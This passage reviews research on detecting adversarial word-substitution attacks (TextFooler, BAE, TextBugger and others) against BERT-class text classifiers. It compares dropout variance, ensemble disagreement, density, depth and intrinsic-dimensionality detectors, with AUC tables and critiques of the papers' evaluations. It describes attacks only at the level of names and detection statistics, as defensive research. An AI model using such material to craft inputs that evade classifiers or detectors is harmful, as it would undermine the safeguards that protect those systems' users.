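SNLI is the exception, where model uncertainty beats softmax confidence by 5.5 points, probably because SNLI contains more clean examples that are ambiguous. BERT classifies 89.4% of its pairs correctly, compared with 92.4% to 96.3% of examples in the other datasets. Hu and Khan (2021), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification*, give an example of an ambiguous review, which calls a restaurant bad but its food acceptable for the price. As with the smudged digit, a detector that relies on softmax confidence would flag such a text, while dropout variance should stay low. The same reasoning could explain why mutual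 information outperformed softmax confidence on Smith and Gal's cats and dogs. However, nobody has checked whether the SNLI pairs that softmax confidence wrongly flags are the ambiguous ones.

Yin and colleagues report that neighbourhood uncertainty, by contrast, is typically less useful on SNLI, and suggest that random masking produces poor neighbours for this task. The texts average only 8.3 words, so masking even one word can remove the evidence for the correct answer.

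Averaged over all four attacks and four datasets, ADDMU's AUC is 3.5 points above that of softmax confidence. Most of this lead comes from SNLI, where it averages 8.5 points, compared with 1.9 on the other three datasets. Model uncertainty alone beats softmax confidence in only six of the 16 combinations of attack and dataset. Four of the six involve the Pruthi attack, including the one with by far the largest gap (86.8% against 69.2%, on SNLI). On the other three attacks, model uncertainty is on average slightly worse than softmax confidence.

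Model uncertainty detects TextBugger's adversarial examples less well than softmax confidence does on all four datasets, although TextBugger, like the Pruthi attack, misspells words. This suggests that dropout is not good at spotting misspellings in general, even though a misspelt word breaks into pieces that the model has rarely seen together. The Pruthi results are also less certain than the others, at least on SST-2, where the attack produced just 111 adversarial sentences.

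### A cleaner test of dropout

The RoBERTa tests isolate dropout better. For this model Yin and colleagues computed model uncertainty from 20 passes at a 10% dropout rate and did not mask any tokens. They ran these tests only on SST-2 and AG News. The table gives the AUC of model uncertainty minus that of softmax confidence, in percentage points:

| Attack | BERT, SST-2 | RoBERTa, SST-2 | BERT, AG News | RoBERTa, AG News |
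|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | −2.1 | +1.3 | −3.0 | +0.4 |
| BAE | −0.2 | +3.2 | −1.9 | −1.3 |
| Pruthi | +2.7 | +6.2 | +4.0 | +4.5 |
| TextBugger | −1.6 | +0.6 | −2.8 | +0.5 |

Dropout variance beats softmax confidence in seven of eight tests on RoBERTa but only two of eight on BERT. The paper's main tables report the BERT results, so a reader who looked only at those would underrate dropout variance.

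The reason for the difference is unclear because the model and the settings changed together. The dropout rate may explain it. Gal and Ghahramani's argument for reading the spread as model uncertainty concerns a network that uses the same dropout in training and in testing. Only the BERT tests doubled the usual rate. However, *To BAN or not to BAN* suggests that rates other than the training rate might give better estimates of reliability. Running BERT with the RoBERTa settings would help explain the difference, but the paper does not report such a test.

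ADDMU also had a preliminary test on a BiLSTM, an older and much smaller network that reads text forwards and backwards. ADDMU's F1 against TextFooler was 93.7% at a 10% false positive rate, where perfect recall would give 95.2%. The comparison omits softmax confidence, so it doesn't show how much of this success required the more elaborate signals.

None of these results directly supports the reason originally given for images, because attacks that stop at the first error leave their texts near the decision boundary, where both of ADDMU's scores are likely to be high anyway. Yin and colleagues built their far-boundary examples to remove this shortcut, and those results belong with the discussion of test examples.

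### Settings chosen with attacked examples

Yin and colleagues call ADDMU unsupervised because they did not train it on adversarial examples, but they did use such examples to choose its settings. For each dataset, they compared dropout rates, masking rates, and numbers of passes and copies on 100 attacked texts from outside the test set. The options they list allow 384 combinations, not counting the choice of whether to mask tokens in the dropout score.

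This is milder supervision than fitting a classifier to attacks, as Feinman and colleagues did for images, but it may still account for part of a one-point lead. Softmax confidence has no settings to tune, and Yin and colleagues kept the settings recommended in the original papers for two of the rival detectors. They also do not state which attack produced the 100 texts. If it was the same attack as in the test, the results are weak evidence of how ADDMU would do against an attack its users had not foreseen.

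Like ADDMU, *On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection* (2023) chose its settings on attacked validation texts, even though it describes its detector as "data-free".

### Which texts are easy to attack

Raina and Gales (2023) found in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* that a classifier's uncertainty on clean texts predicted poorly which of them were easy to attack. If uncertainty shows how close a text is to the decision boundary, it should also predict how easy the text is to attack, because a text near the boundary should need only a small change to cross it.

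They measure a text's attackability by the smallest change that fools the classifier:

δ̂ = min G(x, x′), over all permitted x′ that change the prediction

G is the distance between the original and altered texts, computed as one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. For TextFooler, a text counts as attackable if δ̂ is below 0.15 and robust if it is above 0.35. Finding δ̂ requires attacking the text repeatedly, which is slow, so a quick way to predict it would be useful, for example to choose texts for adversarial training.

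The classifier to protect was Electra, another model of BERT's size. Raina and Gales compared three ways to predict which texts were attackable: Electra's softmax confidence, the average confidence of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, and small networks trained on those three models' embeddings. On film-review sentences, the two confidence measures had F1 scores of 0.244 and 0.243, and the trained networks scored 0.461. On tweets labelled with one of six emotions, the scores were 0.457, 0.457 and 0.516.

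The confidence measures may be even worse at detection than they look. Raina and Gales again report the best F1 at any threshold, so no method can score lower than it would by flagging every text. The two confidence measures have nearly identical scores on both datasets, which would make sense if neither did better than that minimum.

The networks trained on one attack did not work on another. When the test used BAE instead of TextFooler, all three methods had an F1 of 0.555 on the film reviews and 0.582 or 0.583 on the tweets. Flagging every text gives an F1 of 0.555 if 38% of the texts are attackable, so it looks very much as if none of the methods could tell attackable texts from the rest.

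Raina and Gales traced the failure to the attacks. They ranked the texts by δ̂ under TextFooler and under BAE, and the rank correlation was below 0.2 for every model and both datasets. TextFooler, BAE and two further attacks each succeeded on between 61% and 85% of the texts that the models had classified correctly, but at least one of the four succeeded on 96% to 98%. Each attack permits different word swaps, so a text that resists one may be vulnerable to another. In their earlier work on images, the trained predictor had carried over to new attacks. This difference between images and text does seem to come from the need to choose among discrete replacements, but it concerns how vulnerable a clean input is, not how to detect an altered one.

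Raina and Gales tested only softmax confidence, so dropout variance and ensemble disagreement might do better. Their result is also consistent with the fairly high AUCs of softmax confidence in the ADDMU tests. An attack that stops at the first error leaves the text close to the decision boundary, however far away the original was. Low confidence can therefore help detect texts that have been attacked, even if it doesn't help predict which texts are vulnerable.

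### Disagreement between separately trained models

Smith and Gal proposed ensembles as a remedy for dropout's blind spots, but few tests of ensemble disagreement on adversarial text seem to have been published. Hu and Khan observed in 2021 that uncertainty had been studied less in language than in vision. The existing tests used networks of different designs rather than the five copies of one network that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend.

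*Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used a two-model ensemble, pairing TextCNN, a convolutional network, with an LSTM, which reads the words in order, and attacked one of the two. The simplest detector flags a text when the two models give different labels. It fails when the attack fools both, which happened with 20% to 55% of the adversarial texts, depending on the dataset and on which model the attack targeted.

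Their improved detector also flags a text when the models agree on the label but differ enough in their probabilities. It measures the difference by the KL divergence:

KL = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

In one example, an attack changed "an appealingly juvenile trifle" to "a delightful childish trifle" in a positive film review, and both models then classified the review as negative. TextCNN gave that label a probability of 0.966 and the LSTM gave it 0.681. The divergence was 0.26, above the threshold of 0.11, so the detector flagged the text even though both models had made the same mistake.

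The test mixed 3,642 adversarial texts from three attacks with as many clean ones:

| Model attacked | Different labels: caught | Different labels: false alarms | With KL threshold: caught | With KL threshold: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCNN | 60% | 12% | 82% | 26% |
| LSTM | 65% | 8% | 83% | 21% |

The KL threshold catches about 20 percentage points more of the attacks but at least doubles the false alarms. Much of the problem is that the models were not very accurate. On film-review sentences they were right 78% to 80% of the time, so they often disagreed about clean texts too, and the KL detector flagged 25% to 39% of the clean texts. Dong and colleagues report neither an AUC nor a comparison with softmax confidence. Their method was stricter than ADDMU's in one respect, because they chose the thresholds using only clean texts, some classified correctly and some incorrectly.

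Fooling TextCNN and the LSTM at once is much harder than fooling either one alone. Attackers with full access to the models fooled a single model between 58% and 97% of the time, depending on the dataset. Attacks on the pair succeeded on 1.6% of news stories, 6.5% of long film reviews and 28% of film-review sentences.

Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues (2021) used a larger and stronger group of models in *SEPP*. They compared the attacked model, a convolutional network or a BiLSTM, with four others, including large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. For each text, they recorded how much each other model's probability for the predicted class differed from the attacked model's, and how many of the four chose a different class. They trained a small network on attacked and clean texts to decide from these measurements whether a text had been attacked. In their example, swapping two words in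 a review of *Caddyshack II* moved the convolutional network from 87% negative to 68% positive, while the other four models still classified the review as negative.

SEPP distinguished adversarial from clean IMDB reviews with 96.3% accuracy when the attack targeted the convolutional network. Simple voting among the five models reached 94.6% or 94.8%, depending on how the votes were counted, so most of SEPP's accuracy seems to come from disagreement among the models.

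A follow-up test strengthens the case for disagreement. Large language models that Nguyen-Son and colleagues had trained directly to recognise adversarial texts also scored 93% to 95% in the same test. But the attack reused the same word swaps, each appearing in over 1,500 training texts on average, so those models could learn which words to look for. With an attack that never repeated a swap, their accuracy on the IMDB reviews fell to 50–51%, no better than guessing, while SEPP still scored 89.6% and voting 89.1%.

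Most of the helpers were much better classifiers than the model they were protecting. On clean reviews, the convolutional network had an accuracy of 88.8% and the large RoBERTa 96.5%. Anyone able to run RoBERTa on every text could use its answer instead. A fairer test would protect a strong model with others of similar strength. Nguyen-Son and colleagues came closer to this with six classifiers on SST-2 and an attack on BERT, but they measured only how often the ensemble gave the right label, not how well it detected attacks. Under TextFooler, the majority vote was right for 43.2% of the texts, down from 89.8% on clean ones. The words that fooled BERT therefore often misled several of the other models, which leaves less disagreement to detect.

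Even so, ensembles may work better on text than on images. In Carlini and Wagner's test, adversarial images that fooled one network also fooled the other 98% of the time, whereas Dong and colleagues found rates of 20% to 55% between text models. The comparison is rough because the image networks differed only in their training data, while the text models also differed in design. Five copies of BERT might share more mistakes than a TextCNN and an LSTM do.

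Training ensemble members to disagree can reduce the mistakes they share. *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples* (2017) proposes a loss with two parts, J = Jₑ + λJₐ. Jₑ penalises wrong answers on clean inputs, and Jₐ penalises agreement between members on randomly altered ones. A version for text would need a suitable kind of random alteration, and ADDMU's masking is one candidate.

Later work has mostly moved away from using dropout variance or ensemble disagreement to detect attacks. *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers* (2024) uses ensembles of text classifiers to resist attacks, without trying to detect them. The SEPP group (Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues) turned from comparing models to comparing versions of the text. Their detector in *VoteTRANS* transforms the input and checks whether the predicted label stays the same. In March 2026, *RTD-Guard*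 compared a new text detector with six established ones, which included density estimates, word-frequency rules and tests that delete or mask words, but did not include dropout variance or ensemble disagreement.

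## Density and distance measures, from images to text

Dropout variance and ensemble disagreement are computed from a model's predictions. Density and distance scores instead compare an input's embedding with those of training examples, so they test more directly whether adversarial inputs lie in regions without training data. The best-known density detector for text, which appeared in March 2022, reached AUCs above 95% on several datasets, but those figures looked much less impressive after a comparison with softmax confidence later that year.

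### Three scores from image research

Feinman and colleagues estimated density in a network's last hidden layer, just before the class scores. Let φ(x) be the vector that this layer produces for a picture x, and let X be the training pictures of the class that the network predicts. The kernel density score is

K(x) = Σᵢ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²), over all xᵢ in X

Each training picture adds an amount between 0 and 1 that shrinks with distance. If σ is 1, a picture at distance 0.5 adds 0.78 and one at distance 2 adds 0.02. A low total means few pictures of the predicted class lie nearby. The bandwidth σ determines what counts as nearby. If it is too small, the estimate has a spike at each training picture and gaps between them. If it is too large, the estimate blurs the difference between dense and sparse regions. The usual choice is the value that makes the training data most likely.

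Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the individual training examples with a summary of each class. They compute the mean embedding μ_c of each class c, and a covariance matrix Σ that records how much embeddings vary around their class means in each direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance from an embedding z to class c is

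d_c² = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

and the detector uses the distance to the closest class. All classes share one Σ. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) gives the practical reason, which is that a single class often has too few examples for a reliable matrix of its own.

A two-dimensional example shows what the matrix adds. Suppose a class has its mean at (0, 0), both coordinates have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so that the training examples form a narrow cloud along the rising diagonal. Points A = (1, 1) and B = (1, −1) are equally far from the mean in the ordinary sense, at √2 or about 1.41. The variance is 1.8 along the diagonal through A and 0.2 along the diagonal through B. Dividing each point's squared length by the variance in its direction gives

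- for A, d² = 2 / 1.8 = 1.1
- for B, d² = 2 / 0.2 = 10

If the class follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the density at A is about 85 times the density at B. B's combination of coordinates is unusual, although neither coordinate is unusual by itself.

A nearest-neighbour score needs neither a bandwidth nor a Gaussian. It averages the distances from x to the k closest training examples:

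D(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ ‖φ(x) − φ(x₍ᵢ₎)‖, for i = 1, …, k

where x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th closest. The price is that the detector has to store the training embeddings and search them for every input. Local intrinsic dimensionality, the subject of the next section, starts from the same distances.

### How the scores did on images

In Feinman and colleagues' tests, an adversarial image usually had a lower kernel density than its original. This was true of 90.5% to 98.5% of MNIST digits and 70.1% to 98.8% of CIFAR-10 photographs, depending on the attack. They also followed a few digits through the steps of BIM, an iterative attack. The density under the correct class fell while the density under the wrong class rose, and the second usually overtook the first near the step at which the prediction changed. An attacker who continues past that point might therefore reach a region that looks normal for the wrong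 class. The results of the larger tests support this on MNIST, where density fell less often under the longer version of BIM, but not on CIFAR-10, where it fell more often.

Lee and colleagues compared their score with a detector that combined kernel density and softmax confidence. Both detectors used logistic regression to weight their signals, so both needed examples of attacks for training. The table gives AUCs for a DenseNet (a deep image classifier) on CIFAR-10, first with each detector trained on the attack used to test it, then with both trained only on FGSM, a one-step attack. DeepFool, like C&W, searches for a small change that fools the classifier.

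| Attack | Kernel density and confidence, same attack | Kernel density and confidence, FGSM only | Mahalanobis, same attack | Mahalanobis, FGSM only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 86.0% | 86.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| BIM | 96.8% | 3.1% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| DeepFool | 68.1% | 68.3% | 83.4% | 83.4% |
| C&W | 58.7% | 53.2% | 87.3% | 88.0% |

The 3.1% means the detector ranked almost every BIM image as less suspicious than a clean one. It had probably learned from FGSM that low confidence indicates an attack, and BIM made the network more confident. The Mahalanobis detector kept its performance on all three unfamiliar attacks.

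The comparison does not isolate the choice of distance, however, because Lee and colleagues' detector also combined scores from several layers and adjusted the images before scoring them. It shifted every pixel slightly in the direction that raised the score, which tends to separate normal from abnormal pictures. They measured the effect of these additions on a different task, telling CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers. Softmax confidence had an AUC of 89.9%, the plain Mahalanobis score from the last layer 93.9%, and the full method 99.1%. The additions therefore accounted for more than half of the gain over softmax confidence. The text detectors below use neither addition, because the pixel shift has no direct counterpart for words and training the layer weights requires attacked examples.

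### Adapting the scores to BERT

Applying these scores to text first requires choosing which embedding represents the input. Convolutional image networks pose a milder version of this problem because each layer produces a grid of values, which Lee and colleagues averaged. The smaller BERT produces a vector of 768 numbers for each token at every layer, and detectors usually keep only the first-position vector, which BERT uses for classification. Averaging over all tokens would be closer to the image method, but it could dilute the effect of one swapped word among the unchanged words.

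The choice of layer also matters. Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers often separated abnormal images better than the last one did, and they used the logistic regression to weight each layer. Anyone building a detector without adversarial examples has to choose the layer in advance. The last layer is the natural choice because the model's prediction is based on it.

The covariance matrix is the hardest part to estimate. For 768 dimensions it has 295,296 distinct entries, and a training set may offer only a few thousand texts per class. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, found that BERT and RoBERTa embeddings have variances of around 10⁻¹² in some directions. Because the Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance, these directions can dominate it. An error of 0.001 in the estimated mean along such a direction adds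 (0.001)² / 10⁻¹², or one million, to the squared distance. Errors of this size are realistic, since the relative error in the mean was still about one part in a thousand in a simulation with 768 dimensions and more than 16,000 samples.

Outliers add to the problem. Yoo and colleagues plotted BERT's embeddings of SST-2 sentences in two dimensions and found some training examples far from both classes. These examples pulled the estimated means towards them and distorted the covariance.

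### Robust density estimation

Their detector, robust density estimation (RDE), deals with the unstable directions and the outliers in separate steps:

1. Run 8,000 training texts through the classifier and keep the vector that enters its final classification step.
2. Reduce each vector from 768 numbers to 100 with kernel PCA. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the straight directions along which the data vary most. The kernel version compares vectors through a curve like the one in Feinman and colleagues' density score, which lets it also capture curved patterns.
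3. For each class, estimate a mean and a covariance from the most tightly packed part of the data. The method, minimum covariance determinant (MCD), looks for the subset of examples whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, which corresponds to the smallest enclosing ellipsoid.
4. For a new text, apply the same reduction and compute the Gaussian density of the result under the predicted class. Flag the text if the density is low.

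The reduction cuts the number of distinct covariance entries from 295,296 to 5,050. By default, MCD uses a fraction (N + P + 1) / 2N of a class's examples, where N is the number of examples and P the number of dimensions. With 4,000 examples and 100 dimensions, this is 51%, so nearly half of the training texts don't affect the estimate in this step. Fitting everything takes about 25 seconds.

Unlike the image method, RDE uses a single layer, gives each class its own covariance, and measures density under the predicted class even if another class is closer. It also needs no attacked texts for training or for choosing its settings, so it is less supervised than Lee and colleagues' detector and ADDMU.

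The AUCs for TextFooler attacks on BERT show what each step contributes:

| Dataset | Gaussian in 768 dimensions | With kernel PCA | With kernel PCA and MCD (RDE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 94.5% | 96.8% | 97.7% |
| AG News | 93.5% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| SST-2 | 79.8% | 86.3% | 87.7% |

Kernel PCA accounts for most of the improvement. Ordinary PCA was less effective, reaching 95.2% on IMDB. The plain Gaussian did badly on Yelp with BERT, where its AUC was 66.5%, compared with 96.4% for RDE. With RoBERTa the two were close, at 96.3% and 97.0%.

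Yoo and colleagues present the plain Gaussian as Lee and colleagues' method without the logistic regression, but it is arguably a weak version of that method. Their algorithm estimates a separate 768-dimensional covariance matrix for each class, whereas Lee and colleagues pooled all classes into one matrix. Pooling might have prevented some of the instability.

### The benchmark

Testing detectors on text is slow because each attack may query the classifier hundreds of times. The slowest case took up to 44 hours to produce 5,000 attacked film reviews. Yoo and colleagues therefore published their attacked texts as a benchmark. It covers four datasets (IMDB, AG News, SST-2 and Yelp) and four classifiers (a convolutional network, an LSTM, BERT and RoBERTa). The attacks are TextFooler, BAE, PWWS (which takes synonyms from the dictionary WordNet) and a stricter version of TextFooler that allows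 only very close substitutes.

The tests covered only BERT and RoBERTa. The strict version of TextFooler also produced too few adversarial examples on SST-2, about 80 from 1,700 attempts, which left 30 combinations. RDE had the best AUC in 29 of them. The exception was PWWS attacks on BERT with SST-2, where a word-frequency detector led by 86.7% to 86.6%.

RDE performed strongly in the benchmark against perplexity, word frequency and the plain Gaussian. The benchmark did not include softmax confidence, so it could not show whether RDE improved on that baseline.

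RDE was weaker on SST-2, where its AUCs ranged from 80.6% to 90.4%. Yoo and colleagues suggest that short texts may be the cause, since the median SST-2 sentence has 16 words and the median IMDB review has 161. In a second test, against the strict TextFooler on IMDB, RDE had an F1 of 95.0% with equal numbers of clean and adversarial texts. With about nine clean texts for every adversarial one, F1 fell to 73.7%, although AUC stayed near 98.6%.

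AUC dropped sharply for BAE and the strict TextFooler when failed attacks were also counted as inputs to catch. Failed attacks are not adversarial examples, and some are almost identical to the original text. But a company might still want to detect them to keep manipulated reviews out of its statistics.

### The comparison with softmax confidence

In October 2022, Yin and colleagues added the missing comparison with softmax confidence. Against TextFooler on SST-2, RDE had an AUC of 86.5%, compared with 88.0% for softmax confidence. RDE scored lower than softmax confidence in 11 of the 16 combinations of their four ordinary attacks and four datasets.

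On SST-2, AG News and Yelp, the AUCs of RDE and softmax confidence are never more than two points apart. On SNLI, RDE's AUC is 5.4 points higher against BAE and 7.3 higher against Pruthi, but 2.6 lower against TextFooler and 6.0 lower against TextBugger. The average difference over all 16 dataset-attack pairs is close to zero. RDE therefore performs about as well as softmax confidence on these attacks, but it requires a stored density model.

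RDE's AUC on Yelp, for TextFooler attacks on BERT, was 96.4% in its original test but 89.6% in Yin and colleagues' test. The gap remains unexplained, because they say they kept the recommended settings, and their RDE results for AG News and SST-2 are within about a point of the originals. The original Yelp figure is higher than the 90.6% they report for softmax confidence, but the two come from different test sets.

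Yin and colleagues suggest that class-conditional scores such as RDE merely approximate softmax probabilities. Lee and colleagues' original justification for the Mahalanobis score helps to explain how. Suppose each class is a Gaussian, all classes share the covariance Σ, and they are equally common. The logarithm of the odds between classes a and b is then

log [P(a) / P(b)] = (d_b² − d_a²) / 2

When we expand the two squared distances, the term zᵀΣ⁻¹z appears in both and cancels. What remains is linear in z, exactly like the class scores of a softmax classifier. Softmax confidence thus depends on how much closer an embedding is to one class than to another, and ignores how far it is from both. (The derivation runs from Gaussian classes to a softmax classifier. It doesn't prove that a network with a softmax output has Gaussian embeddings, and Lee and colleagues claim only that it might.)

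To see when the two scores part ways, take two classes with means at (−2, 0) and (2, 0) and a variance of 1 in every direction:

| Embedding | Squared distance to the predicted class | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), typical of its class | 0 | 99.97% |
| (0.1, 0), just across the boundary | 3.6 | 60% |
| (2, 3), off to one side | 9 | 99.97% |

Softmax confidence and distance both detect the embedding near the boundary, but only distance detects the one off to the side (third row). If adversarial texts mostly lay off to the side, as the argument about missing training data implies, density should clearly beat softmax confidence, but it did not on these attacks. This suggests that the attacked texts lie mainly between the classes, where an attack would leave them if it stopped searching at the classifier's first error.

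The same example may explain why density can do slightly worse. Clean texts also vary in directions parallel to the decision boundary, which affects their density but not their softmax confidence. If the Gaussian model held exactly in RDE's 100 dimensions, the squared distances of clean texts would average 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. A text moved to the boundary might gain only a few units, which could easily be lost in that variation.

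Yin and colleagues' nearest-neighbour detector, DIST, fits this account well. It averages the distances to the nearest training texts of each class, using 600 neighbours, and takes the difference between classes, much as the log-odds formula does. Its AUC was within half a point of softmax confidence for all four attacks on the two-class datasets, SST-2 and Yelp, but 3.5 to 9.1 points worse on the three-class SNLI. RDE's mixed results on SNLI also show that the approximation is loose there. Far-boundary examples, covered in a later section, are a stricter test because they remove the low confidence.

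### Depth in place of distance

Colombo, Picot and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors*, avoided the covariance matrix altogether. Their detector, LAROUSSE, measures how deep an embedding lies inside the cloud of training embeddings for the predicted class. It uses a quantity called halfspace-mass depth:

D(z) = average share of training embeddings on the same side of a random cut as z

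For each cut, the software projects 32 training embeddings onto a random direction and splits them at a random point in the middle half of their range. If 24 of the 32 fall to the left, a new text on the left scores 24/32 = 0.75 for this cut and one on the right scores 0.25. The detector averages these scores over 10,000 cuts. A central embedding tends to land on the side with more training embeddings and an outlying one on the side with fewer, so a low average suggests that the text may be adversarial. The method doesn't assume the embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution or require inverting a matrix.

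Colombo and colleagues also argue that the score protects against gradient-based attackers because it has no useful gradient. This protection is limited for text because TextFooler works by querying the classifier, without gradients, and an attacker could query a detector in the same way.

Their benchmark, STAKEOUT, covers nine attacks on BERT and RoBERTa, using SST-2, IMDB and AG News. The table gives each detector's average AUC and the share of clean texts it flags when its threshold is set to catch 90% of the attacks. It includes results for both the last layer and the logits, the raw class scores that softmax turns into probabilities.

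| Detector | AUC, BERT | FPR at 90% TPR, BERT | AUC, RoBERTa | FPR at 90% TPR, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (GPT-2) | 76.1% | 58.4% | 77.7% | 56.0% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 88.8% | 49.7% | 89.9% | 44.1% |
| Mahalanobis, logits | 90.1% | 32.3% | 90.0% | 31.9% |
| Depth, last layer | 92.0% | 32.1% | 93.4% | 29.0% |
| Depth, logits | 91.9% | 35.8% | 92.8% | 32.1% |

Depth in the last layer had the highest AUC for both classifiers. But an FPR of 32.1% is far too high for most uses, because if one input in 100 were an attack, fewer than 3% of the alarms would be real. Even with the best possible threshold, LAROUSSE misjudged 17.9% of the texts for RoBERTa and 19.5% for BERT, while the classifiers were wrong on less than 10% of ordinary texts.

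The FPR also varied widely around these averages. On SST-2, it ranged from under 10% for the strict TextFooler to over 70% for the Pruthi attack. On IMDB, drawing a different sample of clean texts could change it by more than 30 points for some attacks. A lead of two or three points in a single test of this kind would therefore mean little, although Colombo and colleagues reduced the problem by averaging over ten samples.

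It is less clear whether depth improves on RDE. Colombo and colleagues attribute their Mahalanobis baseline to Yoo and colleagues, but their formula uses an ordinary mean and covariance and includes neither kernel PCA nor MCD. Those two steps added 3 to 8 AUC points in the TextFooler tests on BERT above, about as much as depth's 3.2-point lead over the last-layer baseline.

Softmax confidence is missing from this comparison too, but the results with logits suggest how it might have done. SST-2 and IMDB have only two logits each, and the difference between them determines the softmax confidence. For the Mahalanobis detector on BERT, replacing 768 numbers with the logits cut the FPR from 49.7% to 32.3%. For the depth detector, the last layer did slightly better than the logits, by 0.1 AUC points on BERT and 0.6 on RoBERTa.

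## Local intrinsic dimensionality, from images to text

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. It uses the same distances as the nearest-neighbour score but does not depend on their overall size. On images, it outperformed kernel density and dropout variance in 2018. Liu and colleagues applied it to BERT in 2022 and found that it detected adversarial examples well on film reviews but much less well on sentence pairs.

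### How LID works

Doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by 4, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 8. In m dimensions the factor is 2^m, so the growth in volume reveals the dimension:

m = ln(V₂ / V₁) / ln(r₂ / r₁)

LID replaces volume with data. If F(r) is the probability that a random example lies within distance r of a point x, then

LID(x) = r · F′(r) / F(r), in the limit as r shrinks to zero

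For data spread evenly over a flat sheet, F(r) grows as r² and the LID is 2, even if the sheet lies in a 768-dimensional space. Real data are less regular, so their LID is rarely a whole number.

Nobody knows F for real data. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, therefore used a maximum-likelihood estimate based on the distances r₁ to r_k from x to its k nearest neighbours:

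LID(x) ≈ −1 / [(1/k) Σᵢ ln(rᵢ / r_k)]

With four neighbours, the calculation goes as follows:

| Distances | ln(rᵢ / r₄) | Average | Estimated LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1.386, −0.693, −0.288, 0 | −0.592 | 1.7 |
| 3, 3.5, 3.8, 4 | −0.288, −0.134, −0.051, 0 | −0.118 | 8.5 |
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | −1.386, −0.693, −0.288, 0 | −0.592 | 1.7 |

The second point has a high LID because its neighbours are all at nearly the same distance from it. This is typical of high dimensions, where most of a ball's volume lies near its surface. The region within half the radius of the centre makes up a quarter of a circle's area but only 1/256 of an eight-dimensional ball's volume.

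The third point's neighbours are ten times as far away as the first point's, but both points have the same LID, because multiplying every distance by a constant doesn't change the ratios. LID therefore doesn't measure closeness or density. Liu and colleagues describe the estimate as smaller when a point's neighbours are "compact", which is misleading if "compact" means close to the point.

Ma and colleagues constructed an example in which LID distinguishes an adversarial point from a normal one but density does not. Each point had 50 neighbours within the same radius, the same average neighbour distance (0.19) and the same kernel density (0.92). The estimated LID was 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

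### Why adversarial images should have a high LID

Ma and colleagues start from the same manifold picture as Feinman and colleagues, in which normal images lie on surfaces with few dimensions. An attacker can change every pixel, and so can push an image in any direction in pixel space. The altered image probably ends up just off the surface, in a region with many more dimensions. Its neighbours are also likely to come from several surfaces, which together span more dimensions than any one of them.

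Moving a point off a surface can raise its estimated LID. Suppose the first point in the table lies on a flat sheet with its four neighbours, and an attack lifts it 4 units straight off the sheet. By Pythagoras' theorem, its distances to them become about 4.1, 4.5, 5.0 and 5.7. These distances are more alike than before, so the estimated LID rises from 1.7 to 5.9.

In this calculation, a larger move gives a higher LID whether or not it fools a classifier. Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021) made a similar point more formally in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*. They argued that earlier work had not fully explained why LID detects attacks, and derived lower and upper bounds on the LID of a moved point. Both bounds, especially the lower one, tend to rise with the size of the move. This justifies using LID to detect large changes, but for a different reason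 than Ma and colleagues gave.

Some evidence from images suggests that the size of the change does not fully explain why adversarial images have a higher LID. Like Feinman and colleagues, Ma and colleagues made noisy images by adding random changes that matched the adversarial ones in size. At the network's final layer, the noisy images had almost the same LID as the clean ones, while the adversarial images had a much higher LID.

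### The image detector and its results

To train the detector, Ma and colleagues proceeded in three steps:

1. Take a minibatch of 100 clean images, and make an adversarial and a noisy version of each.
2. Pass all of them through the classifier. At every layer, estimate each image's LID from its k nearest neighbours among the clean images in the minibatch. The CIFAR-10 network had 26 layers by their count, so each image received 26 values.
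3. Train a logistic regression on these values to separate adversarial images from clean and noisy ones.

They chose k by detection performance, which gave 20 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 30 for SVHN. These are the AUCs on CIFAR-10, with each detector trained on the same attack that it was tested on:

| Attack | Kernel density | Dropout variance | Both | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient | 64.9% | 70.5% | 70.4% | 82.4% |
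| BIM-A | 68.4% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 82.5% |
| BIM-B | 98.7% | 97.3% | 98.9% | 99.8% |
| JSMA | 85.8% | 87.4% | 88.9% | 95.9% |
| C&W | 91.4% | 91.4% | 93.8% | 98.9% |

LID had the highest AUC in all 15 combinations of attack and dataset, although its lead was sometimes less than one point. The comparison did not include softmax confidence.

A detector trained only on the one-step attack still reached 82.3% on BIM-A, 91.6% on BIM-B, 89.9% on JSMA and 93.3% on C&W. A dropout-variance detector trained the same way scored only 2.7% on BIM-B. Its 97.3% in the table must therefore have come from learning to flag unusually *low* variance, the opposite of the original idea.

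These results are strong, but they do not show that LID works for the reason Ma and colleagues proposed. A minibatch of 100 images from ten classes has only about ten per class, so at least half of a clean image's 20 neighbours will usually belong to other classes. The estimate can therefore hardly be the dimension of one class's surface. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator is unstable on such small samples, but argue that training the detector more than makes up for this. Minibatches of 1,000 gave a higher peak AUC than minibatches of 100.

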